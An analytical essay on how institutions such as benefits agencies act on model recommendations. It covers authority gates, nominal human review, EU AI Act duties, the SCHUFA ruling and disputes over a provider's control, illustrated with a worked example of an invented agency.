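# Human re-entry and authority gates when a model recommends an action to an institution

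## How a model's recommendation becomes an institution's act

Public agencies, hospitals, insurers, banks and employers use computer models to recommend what to do about a particular person, such as suspending a benefit, refusing a treatment or rejecting an applicant. The model may be a simple statistical classifier or a large language model. Either way, its recommendation takes effect only when the institution acts on it, using powers that law or contract gives the institution and that some official normally has the job of using. Between the recommendation and the act, there are several points at which somebody could check, refuse or reverse the decision. An *authority gate* is one such point, which a recommendation can pass only if it meets stated conditions or a person with the right powers approves it. *Human re-entry* means that people take back a judgment or task the model had been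 handling, and are still able to do it well.

Institutions tend to say that a human makes the decision. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs Universal Credit, the main benefit for people who are out of work or on low pay. It is testing a model that picks claims for review, and it says staff will make all the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). In October 2026 it also told a member of parliament, in an answer printed in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that it uses no AI to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. Both statements can be true, but they leave open how much the model's pick affects what happens to the claimant. Finding that out requires following a case from beginning to end.

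### The path of a case

A case starts as *data*. New claimants of Universal Credit can ask for an advance while they wait for their first regular payment, and the DWP runs a model on these requests. *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the department's public record of the tool, lists the input as real-time claim data and the *output* as the probability that a request is fraudulent. This output becomes a *recommendation*, a proposal about what the institution should do in this case, only when someone sets a rule such as "send everything above this score to an employee". The DWP's recommendation is only that an employee check the request before the department pays it. Other institutions use models to recommend refusals.

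The next step is *review*. A *reviewer* examines the recommendation before it takes effect and may *override* it by rejecting or replacing it. To guard against *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine, the DWP gives its reviewers a mixture of high-risk requests and requests from a control group, shows them no risk rating, and doesn't tell them that a model made the referral.

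The *decision* is the act by which the institution settles the case and binds both itself and the person. At the DWP, an employee approves or declines the advance. *Execution* carries the decision out. The *effect on the person* can begin well before any refusal. Claimants whom the model flags and a reviewer then approves wait a median of one day longer than those whose requests the system approves automatically. The DWP writes in the same record that a human makes all payment decisions, but if some requests go through automatically, people decide the cases that the model or another control picks out, and no person need look at the others.

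A claimant who thinks the decision is wrong can *contest* it, which means challenging it and having it reviewed again. The DWP offers its standard appeal, with no separate route for cases that came from the model, and a claimant can also ask for an advance again. If the challenge succeeds, *correction* follows. The institution owes the person a *remedy*, such as reversal, back payment or compensation, and it may also need to fix whatever caused the mistake.

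Institutions do not always keep to this order. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, also pays Child Benefit, and in 2025 it used Home Office travel records to find claimants who might have moved abroad. This data match involved no AI model, but it followed the same path. *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), a report by Parliament's spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, documents the case unusually well. HMRC suspended payments as soon as it opened an enquiry and only then asked claimants to prove that they lived in the UK, so it acted before deciding whether they were entitled. HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026), later told a parliamentary committee that in about 23,700 closed cases, some 14,400 people, or six in ten, had been eligible all along. HMRC told the auditors that it had used no automated decision-making and that staff had made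 the suspensions by hand, so human involvement in every case did not prevent these errors.

### An invented benefits agency

In this invented example, a benefits agency (the *institution*, which EU law calls the deployer) buys a model from a company (the *provider*). Each month the agency runs 10,000 people's cases through the model. Of these people, 400 are not entitled to their benefit and 9,600 are.

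The model recommends suspending 600 payments. It is right in 320 of these cases, because the person is not entitled to the money, and wrong in the other 280, where the person is entitled. It also misses 80 of the 400 people who are not entitled.

Reviewers look at all 600 recommendations. They overturn 84 of the 280 wrong ones, leaving 196. They also mistakenly overturn 16 of the 320 right ones, leaving 304. The agency therefore suspends 500 payments, and 196 people lose money they are entitled to.

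| | Not entitled | Entitled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases in the month | 400 | 9,600 | 10,000 |
| Model recommends suspension | 320 | 280 | 600 |
| Reviewers override | 16 | 84 | 100 |
| Agency suspends payment | 304 | 196 | 500 |
| Payment continues | 96 | 9,404 | 9,500 |

Of this model's 600 recommendations, 280 (47%) are wrong, even though it catches 80% of the people who are not entitled (320 of 400) and wrongly flags under 3% of those who are (280 of 9,600). A provider could honestly cite those two rates to present the model favorably. Entitled people outnumber the others by 24 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces many wrong recommendations. If only 200 of the 10,000 people were not entitled and both rates stayed the same, the model would make about 160 right recommendations and 286 wrong ones.

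Review helps, but less than one might hope. The reviewers catch 30% of the wrong recommendations (84 of 280), and the share of suspensions that are wrong falls from 47% to 39% (196 of 500). But the number of people who keep their payments without being entitled to them also rises, from 80 to 96.

These proportions are plausible. In HMRC's pilot, which the National Audit Office also examined, 61% of the enquiries found that the claimant was ineligible, and 39% did not. The 4% of people without entitlement may be high, since the DWP's answer in UK Parliament put benefit fraud at 2.2%, but that figure leaves out honest mistakes, which also lead to payments to people who aren't entitled.

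### Capability and authority

A much better version of a model, even one whose recommendations are all right, has more *capability*, meaning it can propose better actions, but no more *authority*, because authority is a matter of who may bind the institution. *Discovery Foundation Models* (Yang, Yin and Wu, 2026) calls capability and authority to act "different variables" in AI systems for scientific research. A model can design an excellent experiment without permission to run it, and a laboratory robot can run a fixed protocol without choosing the question. The paper proposes tying permission to the particular action and setting, and withdrawing some of it when performance slips, instead of giving a system one overall score for autonomy.

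Authority can also be divided. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (Zheng, Pan and Lan, 2026) defines it as the permission to turn a recommendation into a consequential decision or action, and separates the permission to propose from the permissions to approve, execute, stop or escalate. In the invented agency, the model may propose a suspension, a reviewer may override it, an official may order it, and someone should be able to switch the model off. Zheng and colleagues wrote for laboratories, and they say that nobody has yet tested their framework in real ones. But the distinction does not depend on the setting, and an agency that cannot say who holds each permission has a problem however good its model is.

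The person who holds authority on paper may not control the result. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, "the right to decide", from real authority, "the effective control over decisions". Real authority depends on who has the information. A boss who knows less than a subordinate, or has no time to check, will mostly approve what the subordinate proposes. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the things that shift control to subordinates. An official who had to clear the agency's 600 recommendations alone would face about 30 every working day.

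*Behavioural feasible set* (2026) extends Aghion and Tirole's argument about human subordinates to AI: a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off. A change of rules can have the same effect. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) argues that a system's influence in an organisation can grow with no change in what it can technically do.

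The DWP's advances model, for example, has no formal authority, and reviewers do not see its score, yet it strongly influences whose request gets a second look. The department's own fairness analysis, reported in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026), found that the model was more likely to refer claimants aged 35 and over, although those referrals were less likely to prove correct. "Real people always make the final call," a spokesperson told Trendall. But when the model flagged an older claimant's honest request, the claimant faced an extra check and a wait even if staff made the right decision. Over three years staff rejected about 7,000 of the requests that the model flagged, but the DWP withholds the scale of the tool's use, so outsiders cannot work out how often staff disagreed with it.

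*Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) gives a reasonable test of whether the person who formally decides is also the one who really decides. Whoever authorises an action must not only sign it but also have access to the relevant uncertainty and a working opportunity to alter, limit or refuse it. They don't have to reconstruct every operation of the model, which would be hopeless, but the official in the invented agency ought to know that nearly half of the recommendations are wrong.

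### Assistant, arbiter, manager

How far an official passes that test depends heavily on where the institution has put the model. In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers who used AI systems in their jobs: six doctors, five bank staff and five people whose work the systems scheduled, allocated or otherwise steered. They found the systems in three positions.

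An *assistant* supports a worker who makes the decision and is accountable for it. The doctors' systems flagged anomalies or suggested diagnoses. "We make the final call," said one radiologist, and disagreeing with the systems was an ordinary part of the job.

An *arbiter* is a system that makes the consequential decision, which a worker then has to explain. Automated underwriting systems approved or refused loans, and bank staff told customers the result. One banker, who often didn't know the reason for a refusal, said of refused customers, "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me." Some staff could see that a medical event or natural disaster had caused a bankruptcy, but they had few ways to get the system to take account of it.

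A *manager*'s output becomes the default, so workers have to justify departing from it but not following it. A recruiting director said that once the AI has made a recommendation, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending."

Formally, the doctor and the recruiting director have the same authority, since both receive a recommendation and may reject it. They differ in which answer has bad consequences for them. Lee and colleagues call the general problem *accountability-authority asymmetry*, meaning that workers stay answerable for outcomes after control over those outcomes has moved to the system.

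The invented agency could put the same model in any of the three positions. As an assistant, it would pass 600 cases to officials who examine each one and freely disagree. As an arbiter, it would suspend 600 payments itself, and phone staff would have to explain the 280 mistakes, though they had no part in the decisions. As a manager, it would let officials keep signing the decisions but require them to justify each override in writing, and they would probably override fewer than 100. The override count alone does not show which position the model holds, since 100 overrides out of 600 could come from mediocre reviewers who are free to disagree or from good reviewers under pressure.

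Sixteen interviews cannot show how common each position is. Every doctor in the sample had an assistant and every banker an arbiter, so, as the researchers acknowledge, some of the differences may come from medicine and banking rather than from the position of the model. They also interviewed no customers or patients. The three positions are best treated as a vocabulary, which is useful because the phrase "a human is in the loop" applies to all three and so doesn't distinguish between them.

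### Four things that can fail

HMRC's travel-data exercise went wrong in four places, and a model-driven process can go wrong in the same four.

The roles were unclear. The National Audit Office reports that HMRC had appointed no senior responsible owner for the exercise, and no forum was responsible for approving its move from pilot to routine use. Staff at a workshop in May 2025 redesigned the process because they felt empowered to. Likewise, nobody in the invented agency can name the person who accepted 280 wrong recommendations to get 320 right ones.

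During the pilot, experienced staff checked payroll records for signs of continuing UK employment before HMRC contacted anyone, and this removed 12% of the matches. The workshop moved the check to after the suspension, which left the gate open. When HMRC moved a simplified version of the check earlier again that autumn, it reinstated 5,327 payments, more than a fifth of those it had stopped. The simplified check was more lenient, so the original might not have spared all of these people, but it would surely have spared many. With no gate at all, the invented agency wrongly suspends 280 people a month instead of 196.

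Human review adds no protection when the reviewers cannot judge the recommendation. HMRC moved the payroll check because the experienced staff it had planned to use were not available, and it thought the check too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them. The temporary staff still processed the cases. If the agency's reviewers approved everything, 280 people would wrongly lose their payments, as they would with no gate, but the files would show 600 human approvals. Giving such reviewers more to read may not help. Zheng and colleagues note that explanations and confidence scores have not reliably improved the joint performance of people and AI.

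Finally, the affected person may have no practical way to challenge the decision. HMRC's claimants could formally ask the department to reconsider and then appeal, but many first faced a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions, and they would lose their benefit if they did not reply within a month. HMRC handled over 22,500 calls before it finished. The invented agency gets 196 people's cases wrong each month, and those people face the same difficulty. If none of them manages to challenge the decision, they go without the money and the agency doesn't learn of its mistakes, because in its records their cases look just like the 304 it got right.

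## Who does what: the model's maker, the model, the institution and the official

Four parties are involved in every suspension at the hypothetical benefits agency: the provider that built the model, the model, the agency, and the official who signs the order. Nearly half of the model's recommendations are wrong, but none of the four could discover this alone. The provider knows the model's error rates from its tests, and the agency can estimate how many of its claimants are not entitled to benefits, but calculating the share of wrong recommendations requires both. The official sees one file at a time, and a wrong recommendation looks much like a right one. The model has only the data in the file and what it learned in training, and it cannot ask the claimant anything.

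After a mistake, a regulator can fine the model's maker, a tribunal can order the institution to repay a claimant, and the institution can discipline the official. Nobody can do any of this to the model, so someone else has to answer for what it contributes, and the maker, the institution and the official often disagree about who.

The company that makes a model also decides how it should behave toward the people who use it. OpenAI does this in its Model Spec, a public document that it reorganised in October 2026 around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. OpenAI wants its models to serve what people value and ordinarily to treat instructions as the clearest signal of that, but within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets and subject to human oversight. An agency using such a model would therefore give instructions within limits that another organisation set. OpenAI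 also reasons that more capable models need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. That makes sense for a general assistant, but in a benefits agency an official should step in at that point. If the rules don't cover a claimant who missed a letter while in hospital, the agency has to decide what to do, because the model has no power to make policy for it.

### Design for the provider, staffing for the institution

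The EU's AI Act divides human oversight between the provider and the institution. Its heaviest duties apply to systems it classes as *high-risk*. The areas it lists include employment and access to essential services, as the law firm Arthur Cox notes, so the agency's model would almost certainly qualify.

Under *Article 14* of the Act, in the European Commission's edition, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the institution to carry out, or do both. The people in charge of oversight must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse that output in any particular case, and halt the system with a stop button or something similar.

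Article 14 requires that people be *able* to do all these things, but it doesn't require anyone to review each case before the institution acts, with one exception. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, at least two competent people must first confirm the match separately, though this requirement may not apply in policing, migration, border control and asylum. So even if a provider gives the benefits agency an excellent override button, the agency's officials could approve all 600 recommendations a month without using it.

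Whether anyone uses the button depends on the institution. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the institution to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell people when it uses the system to make, or help make, decisions about them. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk as the Act defines it, it must stop using the system and inform the provider and the regulator.

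The requirements of competence and authority are both demanding. HMRC staffed its travel-data exercise with temporary workers and thought the original check was too complicated for them. An EU agency that staffed its model the same way would have trouble showing that it had met the competence requirement. An official who has to defend every override may not really have authority.

The supplier and the institution can each be fined up to €15 million or, for companies, 3% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended law. But each member state decides whether and how much to fine its own public authorities. A benefits agency could therefore be fined much less than its supplier, or not at all, for a failure that was mostly the agency's.

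### How an institution becomes a provider

An institution can take on the provider's duties without building the system itself. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, this happens when it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk.

A change of purpose is the easiest of these to make by accident. If the agency buys a general-purpose chatbot for drafting letters and a manager starts asking it which claimants look suspicious, the agency has probably become the provider of a high-risk system. It is then responsible for the design work required by Article 14 as well as the staffing required by Article 26. The chatbot's maker is no longer the provider of that system, but it must still help the agency. An amendment of July 2026 specifies that the maker must supply technical documentation,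 describe known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing.

But it owes none of this if it clearly specified that its product was not to be converted into a high-risk system. A company selling a general chatbot has good reason to say so in its terms. The agency would then have a provider's duties without knowing the system as well as a provider would, so it would be sensible for the agency to stop.

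The meaning of "substantial modification" is less clear, and the Act leaves the details to Commission guidelines. Retraining the model on the agency's own cases might well count, but changing the score at which it recommends a suspension probably would not.

### When the duties begin

None of these three articles binds anyone yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act on 27 July 2026, postponed them. As White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the Act's listed areas, such as employment and public services. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

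The Act will apply to systems already in use only if someone significantly changes their design after the new date, so an employer could keep using an old, unchanged recruitment tool indefinitely without these duties. Public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their systems change. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) calls it unclear whether the postponement covers public authorities, though the amended text and FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) both give the 2030 date.

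If the postponement does cover it, an agency that installed its model in November 2027 could run it for more than two and a half years before it had to comply. The agency would also have a reason not to improve the model in the meantime, even though it makes so many mistakes, because a significant redesign would bring the duties forward.

### Who should have the last word

A provider and an institution can both fulfil their duties under the Act and still disagree about whether a particular action should go ahead. Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, argues that the final decision belongs to the organisation that authorises the action, makes it part of its own work and bears the consequences. A provider may understand the model better than anyone and still be badly placed to judge a particular use of it.

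One of his examples is a model that is about to send a document to an outside law firm. The provider can block obviously unsafe transfers, but it doesn't know whether the firm is on the approved list, whether the account is a company account or a personal one, or whether anyone has cleared the transfer for this matter. The organisation knows these things, or can find out, and it will have to explain itself if the document goes astray. The same is true of the benefits agency. The provider doesn't know that a claimant rang last week to say she was in hospital.

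Wang compares the two candidates on six criteria and rates each of them himself.

| Criterion | What it asks | Provider | Institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequence alignment | Does the party with authority also bear the results? | Weak to moderate | Strong |
| Context sensitivity | Can it tell apart actions that look alike but differ in their setting? | Moderate | Strong |
| Runtime portability | Does the arrangement survive a mixture or change of suppliers? | Weak | Strong |
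| Evidentiary closure | Does it leave a record that will stand up to later scrutiny? | Moderate | Strong |
| Frontier-risk visibility | Can it see dangerous abilities in a model early? | Strong | Moderate |
| Anti-concentration | Does it avoid putting more power in a few companies? | Weak | Strong |

The institution wins five to one on the criteria, but the score means little. Two of the criteria, surviving a change of supplier and leaving a good record, are what Wang's own product-like scheme is designed to achieve. The scheme, Proof-Carrying Agent Actions, attaches a certificate to each action, and Wang acknowledges that his closeness to it may bias him. Without those two criteria, consequences and context still favour the institution, and they are the better reasons.

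Wang concedes that a provider may be able to notice, possibly before release, that a new model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems, and that it may be the only party that can, since no hospital or benefits agency could. He would let the provider decide whether to release a model at all or give it dangerous tools. He also accepts that providers may know of hidden failure modes, and that a uniform rule from one company might work better than the uneven efforts of thousands of institutions. He treats these as reasons for providers to disclose more and set minimum safeguards, but he denies that they entitle a provider to decide which payments a bank may make or which files a hospital may share.

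That seems right as far as it goes, but Wang's "consequence-bearer" is always an organisation. At the benefits agency, the 196 entitled people who lose their payments each month bear the consequences first and most severely. The agency bears them only if those people complain, a tribunal reverses the suspensions or a newspaper takes an interest. Wang warns that a provider with the final decision would have "authority without consequence", but so does an agency whose victims rarely manage to complain. Claimants can't decide their own cases, but on Wang's reasoning, the agency's right to make the final decision should depend on how easily claimants can hold it accountable for its mistakes.

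Wang's evidence about current practice is also weaker than his argument. He cites an IBM survey in which two-thirds of technology chiefs said they were accountable for AI systems they did not fully control. This suggests that the mismatch between responsibility and control is common, but it doesn't show that institutions decide better once they have control. His worked examples concern documents, production systems and access rights inside a business, and none is a decision about what a member of the public is entitled to.

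### "The tool does not decide"

Providers often say that their product only supports a human decision. This can be true and still leave out most of what matters, as a recruitment case shows. A large municipality was considering buying a tool that interviews job applicants by chat, and first had an outside firm assess it. *Transparent Information Flow Modeling for Role-Aware AI Act Assessment* (Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang, 2026) mapped what information reached whom at each step. The vendor had classed the tool as high-risk but stressed that it only supported recruiters and made no hiring decisions.

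The tool's chat module asks the questions and records the answers, and a separate scoring module gives each answer a number. The system then adds these up with weights and gives the recruiter a ranked list of candidates. The recruiter can read every answer in any candidate's file but cannot edit the scores to change the ranking. A recruiter with hundreds of applicants can accept the list in a moment, but has to work around the software to disagree with it properly.

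In some cases the tool passed the scoring to outside human assessors, and the recruiter's screen did not show when this had happened. This mattered because the assessors read the whole interview, while the models scored one answer at a time with most of the personal cues removed. The vendor had tested its most-used models and found no detectable bias by gender or ethnicity, but those tests could not show whether the human assessors were biased.

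Brännström and colleagues also worked out how the same tool would behave at three points in the municipality's process. It could filter applicants before the usual video interviews, give a score for recruiters to consider beside their own, or replace the interviews and draw up the shortlist. In the third case, recruiters would still choose, but only from the tool's shortlist and without having seen an interview. The vendor's statement about not making decisions would be the same in all three cases. The researchers regard filtering as the mildest option because the process discards the scores afterwards and recruiters carry on as before, but this is true only for applicants who pass the filter. The tool decides the outcome for anyone it filters out, unless a recruiter reviews the rejections.

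They conclude that the vendor's description of the tool's intended use both promotes human oversight and shifts responsibility onto the buyer, and that a company supplying the information on which a decision rests bears some responsibility for the result. The analysis covers a single tool before the municipality used it, so it contains no hiring outcomes. Brännström also co-owns the firm that did the paid assessment. But the missing edit function and the undisclosed human scoring are facts about the product, and they support the conclusion largely independently of the method.

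The EU's AI Act exempts systems from its high-risk rules if they do only preparatory work. In draft guidelines of May 2026, Mayer Brown reports, the European Commission took the view that pointing an official to relevant data could count as preparatory, but that a specific recommendation or evaluation does not because it plays a "decisive role". By Arthur Cox's account, the drafts also make clear that human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk, so a vendor could not earn the exemption just by leaving the decision to a human. The EU's Court of Justice had already treated some credit scores as decisions in themselves in its 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling.

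Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software many large employers use to screen applicants, for discrimination by race, age and disability. He says that employers using the software turned him down for more than 100 jobs. Workday replied that it was not the employer and did not make the hiring decisions. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the main claims proceed, on the theory that Workday could be liable under the same laws as the employers if it acted as their *agent*, doing their traditional job of rejecting some applicants and advancing others. In May 2025 the judge allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. Neither ruling found that the software discriminates. Without the agency theory, the employer and the vendor could each say that the other had rejected the applicant.

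An adviser writing for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says that institutions preparing for the AI Act repeatedly make the mistake of thinking "That is the vendor's job." They see how much the Act demands of providers and overlook that Article 26 places obligations on them.

### Control after the sale

A provider can affect an institution's decisions long after the sale. If the agency reaches the model over the internet, the provider may be able to update it, alter its safeguards or withdraw it. Suppose an update makes the invented model's scores run slightly higher. The agency's threshold hasn't changed, but the model now recommends 900 suspensions a month instead of 600. An official who had about 30 cases to clear each working day now has 45, and will presumably look at each less carefully. More people lose their payments without anyone at the agency having decided that more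 should.

A buyer can take back some of this control. Fontys ICT, a Dutch university of applied sciences, ran a six-month pilot in which 300 people reached commercial models only through the university's own gateway. Huijts and Suilen (2025), in *Institutional AI Sovereignty Through Gateway Architecture*, explain that the university wanted to stop inheriting its vendors' priorities. The university's software licences already included Microsoft's Copilot when SURF, the Dutch research and education network, advised against using it because of privacy risks.

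The university uses the gateway to decide which groups may use which models, cap their spending and send most traffic to servers in the EU. When a vendor retires a model, staff change a setting and users' software stays the same. Huijts and Suilen are praising a system they built, and people used it for study and office work, where mistakes do much less harm than in deciding claims. A gateway also can't prevent a vendor from withdrawing a model, but an agency with a similar system could at least test a new version on old cases, where the right answers are known, before using it on new ones.

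The best-known dispute over a provider's continuing control is between Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that the department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. When talks failed, the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The designation restricts the use of Claude by the military, and by its contractors in their work for the department.

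The department argues that the armed forces cannot depend on a supplier that has a say in lawful military operations. According to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court that a government can simply not buy a product it dislikes, and that the label normally goes to companies from countries the US regards as adversaries. Anthropic says the government is shutting it out for disagreeing.

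The department used two statutes, which led to two court cases, as Anthropic (2026) set out in its brief. In August 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful, but on 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, found sufficient grounds for the department's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems was a national-security risk. The majority also accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a national-security risk, according to a November 2026 note by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

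On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In its petition, Anthropic argues that the September ruling gives the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The ruling stands for now, and the court had not answered the petition by 20 November, when Morse (2026) judged in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that a rehearing was likely.

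Wang's framework doesn't settle this dispute. The department authorises the operations, knows their context and is accountable for them, which on his view gives it the final say. But Anthropic wanted to exclude whole categories of use, not to approve particular strikes or searches, and that looks more like the decision to release a dangerous capability, which Wang leaves with the provider. The courts haven't settled the dispute either, since they have ruled only on whether the department could lawfully apply its label. Few hospitals or benefits agencies will face a dispute like this, but they would still do well to agree with the provider on forbidden uses, updates and withdrawal before the model becomes hard to replace.

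### Dividing the work at the benefits agency

The agency should keep most of the powers, and it is most likely to give away control of the threshold, because this looks like a technical setting. The provider will normally set a default, but moving the threshold changes how many entitled people lose their money for each correct suspension, and a named person at the agency should have to accept that trade-off. The provider should show the trade-off at several settings, which it can do only if the agency tells it roughly how many claimants are not entitled.

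The provider and the agency must both agree to a new version of the model, because only the provider can make it and only the agency can judge whether it suits the agency's cases. In the allocation below, which goes further than the AI Act requires, the model makes recommendations but no decisions, and people are accountable for what happens to those recommendations.

| What someone must settle | Who settles it | What the provider owes | Who answers if it goes wrong |
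|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: when the agency may suspend a payment | The agency's leadership, within the law | A clear statement of what the model is for and where it fails | The agency |
| Threshold: what score leads to a recommendation | A named senior manager | Error rates at several thresholds | That manager, on the agency's behalf |
| Model version: whether to adopt an update | The same manager, after a trial on past cases | Notice of changes, and the old version until the trial ends | The provider for a faulty update, the agency for adopting it untested |
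| Decision: whether to suspend this person's payment | The official, who is free to refuse | A working override and a way to stop the system | The official for careless judgment, the agency if the official lacked time, training or power to refuse |
| Remedy: how to put a wrong suspension right | An agency officer who had no part in the suspension | Help in finding the cause, and a corrected model | The agency to the claimant, the provider to the agency under their contract |

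## When the law treats a recommendation as the decision

An institution can assign a decision to an official on paper and later find that, in law, the model made it. EU and UK data protection law reserves its strongest safeguards for *solely automated* decisions, in which no person really takes part. Once someone does take part, the institution no longer owes the person affected most of those safeguards, including the right to have a human reconsider the case. The institution therefore has a reason to include a person even if that person does nothing useful. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's councils, describes two legal roles for human review. It helps determine whether a decision is solely automated, and data protection law can also require it.

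Suppose the hypothetical benefits agency gives all 600 of its monthly recommendations to one reviewer, whose name goes on every file. She spends 40 seconds on each recommendation and approves 98% of them, so she finishes the month's cases in six hours and 40 minutes and overrides 12. Even if all 12 overrides correct mistakes by the model, 268 entitled people lose their payments, compared with 196 under the more careful reviewers in the original example.

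### The EU's ban on solely automated decisions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Suspending a benefit has such effects. The EU's Court of Justice reads the article as a ban that applies whether or not anyone invokes it.

An institution may make such a decision only if it is necessary to enter into or perform a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and lays down safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. A benefits agency would normally have to rely on such a law. Even then, the person must be able to obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the result, and has a right to meaningful information about the logic involved.

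All this depends on the word "solely", and regulators don't accept that a signature is enough to get around it. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, has summarised its own guidance and that of the EU's regulators. It says reviewers should not "routinely" apply the system's recommendation. They must weigh it up and interpret it, and they need the authority and competence to go against it. If a reviewer approves 98% of recommendations in 40 seconds each, it looks very much as if she is applying them routinely, but a claimant who gets a letter with her signature on it can't know how long she spent on the case.

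### The credit score that was already a decision

In a case about a German credit score, the Court of Justice held that a score can count as the decision even when a lender formally signs off on it. SCHUFA, a private company, predicts how likely people are to repay a loan and supplies the predictions to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA had passed on negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some that she said was wrong.

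SCHUFA told OQ her score and roughly how it calculates scores. It refused to say which factors it had used or how much each one counted, citing trade secrecy. It added that it only sent out information and that its customers made the decisions. The recruitment vendor and Workday offered the same defence. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse declined to order SCHUFA to do more, so OQ went to court in Wiesbaden. That court referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union in Luxembourg.

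In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA ruling, the judges took the conditions of Article 22 in turn:

1. There must be a decision. The judges held that this concept is broad enough to include the result of a calculation, such as a credit score.
2. The decision must be solely automated. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was *profiling*, the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, so the judges treated this condition as met.
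3. The decision must affect the person significantly. The Wiesbaden court had found that when a consumer asks a bank for a loan, a low score leads to refusal "in almost all cases". The bank "draws strongly" on the score, so the score itself has a significant effect.

In the second step, the judges applied the word "solely" to the production of the score rather than to the refusal of the loan, so nothing the bank's staff did afterwards could make the score less automated.

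The judges gave a practical reason for this. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would owe OQ no explanation, because it would have decided nothing. The bank might owe her one but generally couldn't give it, because it didn't know how the score worked. Splitting the scoring and the refusal between two companies could therefore deny her an explanation that a single company doing both would have had to give.

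The ruling left credit scoring legal but meant that SCHUFA needed one of the three exceptions, and the judges left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law supplied one. They also set no numerical threshold for "strongly". A reviewer who follows 98% of the recommendations would surely be relying on them strongly, but it's much less clear whether reviewers who follow 83%, as in the original example, would be.

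The ruling is harder to apply to the benefits agency, because SCHUFA and the bank were separate organisations, each responsible for its own use of personal data. The judges limited their answer to a score that a credit agency passes to a third party. A benefits agency that runs a bought-in model on its own cases is responsible for both the score and the suspension. It can't claim that another organisation holds the explanation, so that part of the Court's reasoning doesn't apply. But the agency would be unwise to rely on this difference to escape the ruling, since a broad meaning of "decision" doesn't depend on how many organisations are involved, and the judges were worried about institutions avoiding Article 22 by calling the automated part preparatory.

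### Uber's automatic suspensions

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, the largest penalty for breaking the ban. According to the regulator, Uber had no reviewer. *Uber fined 825 million euros over automated suspensions* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that only Meta had received a bigger fine.

According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the Dutch authority found that Uber automatically deactivated drivers' accounts, temporarily if it suspected fraud or customers rated the drivers too low, and permanently if the low ratings persisted. The authority also found that Uber did not tell drivers enough about this. The incidents took place between 2018 and 2022, and the case began with complaints from 171 French drivers. Uber has stopped the practices but has appealed, and no court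 has given a final ruling.

Uber disputes part of the account. According to a report carried by Euronext, the company said it had never automated permanent deactivations and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. Its systems flagged drivers for fraud when, for example, they classified a route as a detour taken to inflate the fare.

A driver whose account is blocked can't take rides or earn anything from Uber, and the Dutch authority treated even temporary blocks as decisions that significantly affected drivers. A benefits agency therefore can't avoid Article 22 by saying that it has only suspended a payment while it investigates, as HMRC did with Child Benefit.

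The Uber case offers little guidance on nominal reviewers, though. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator, which worked with the Dutch one, records a "complete absence of human intervention" in these deactivations. If Uber had paid someone to click "approve" every 40 seconds, the regulators would have had to decide whether that counted as human intervention.

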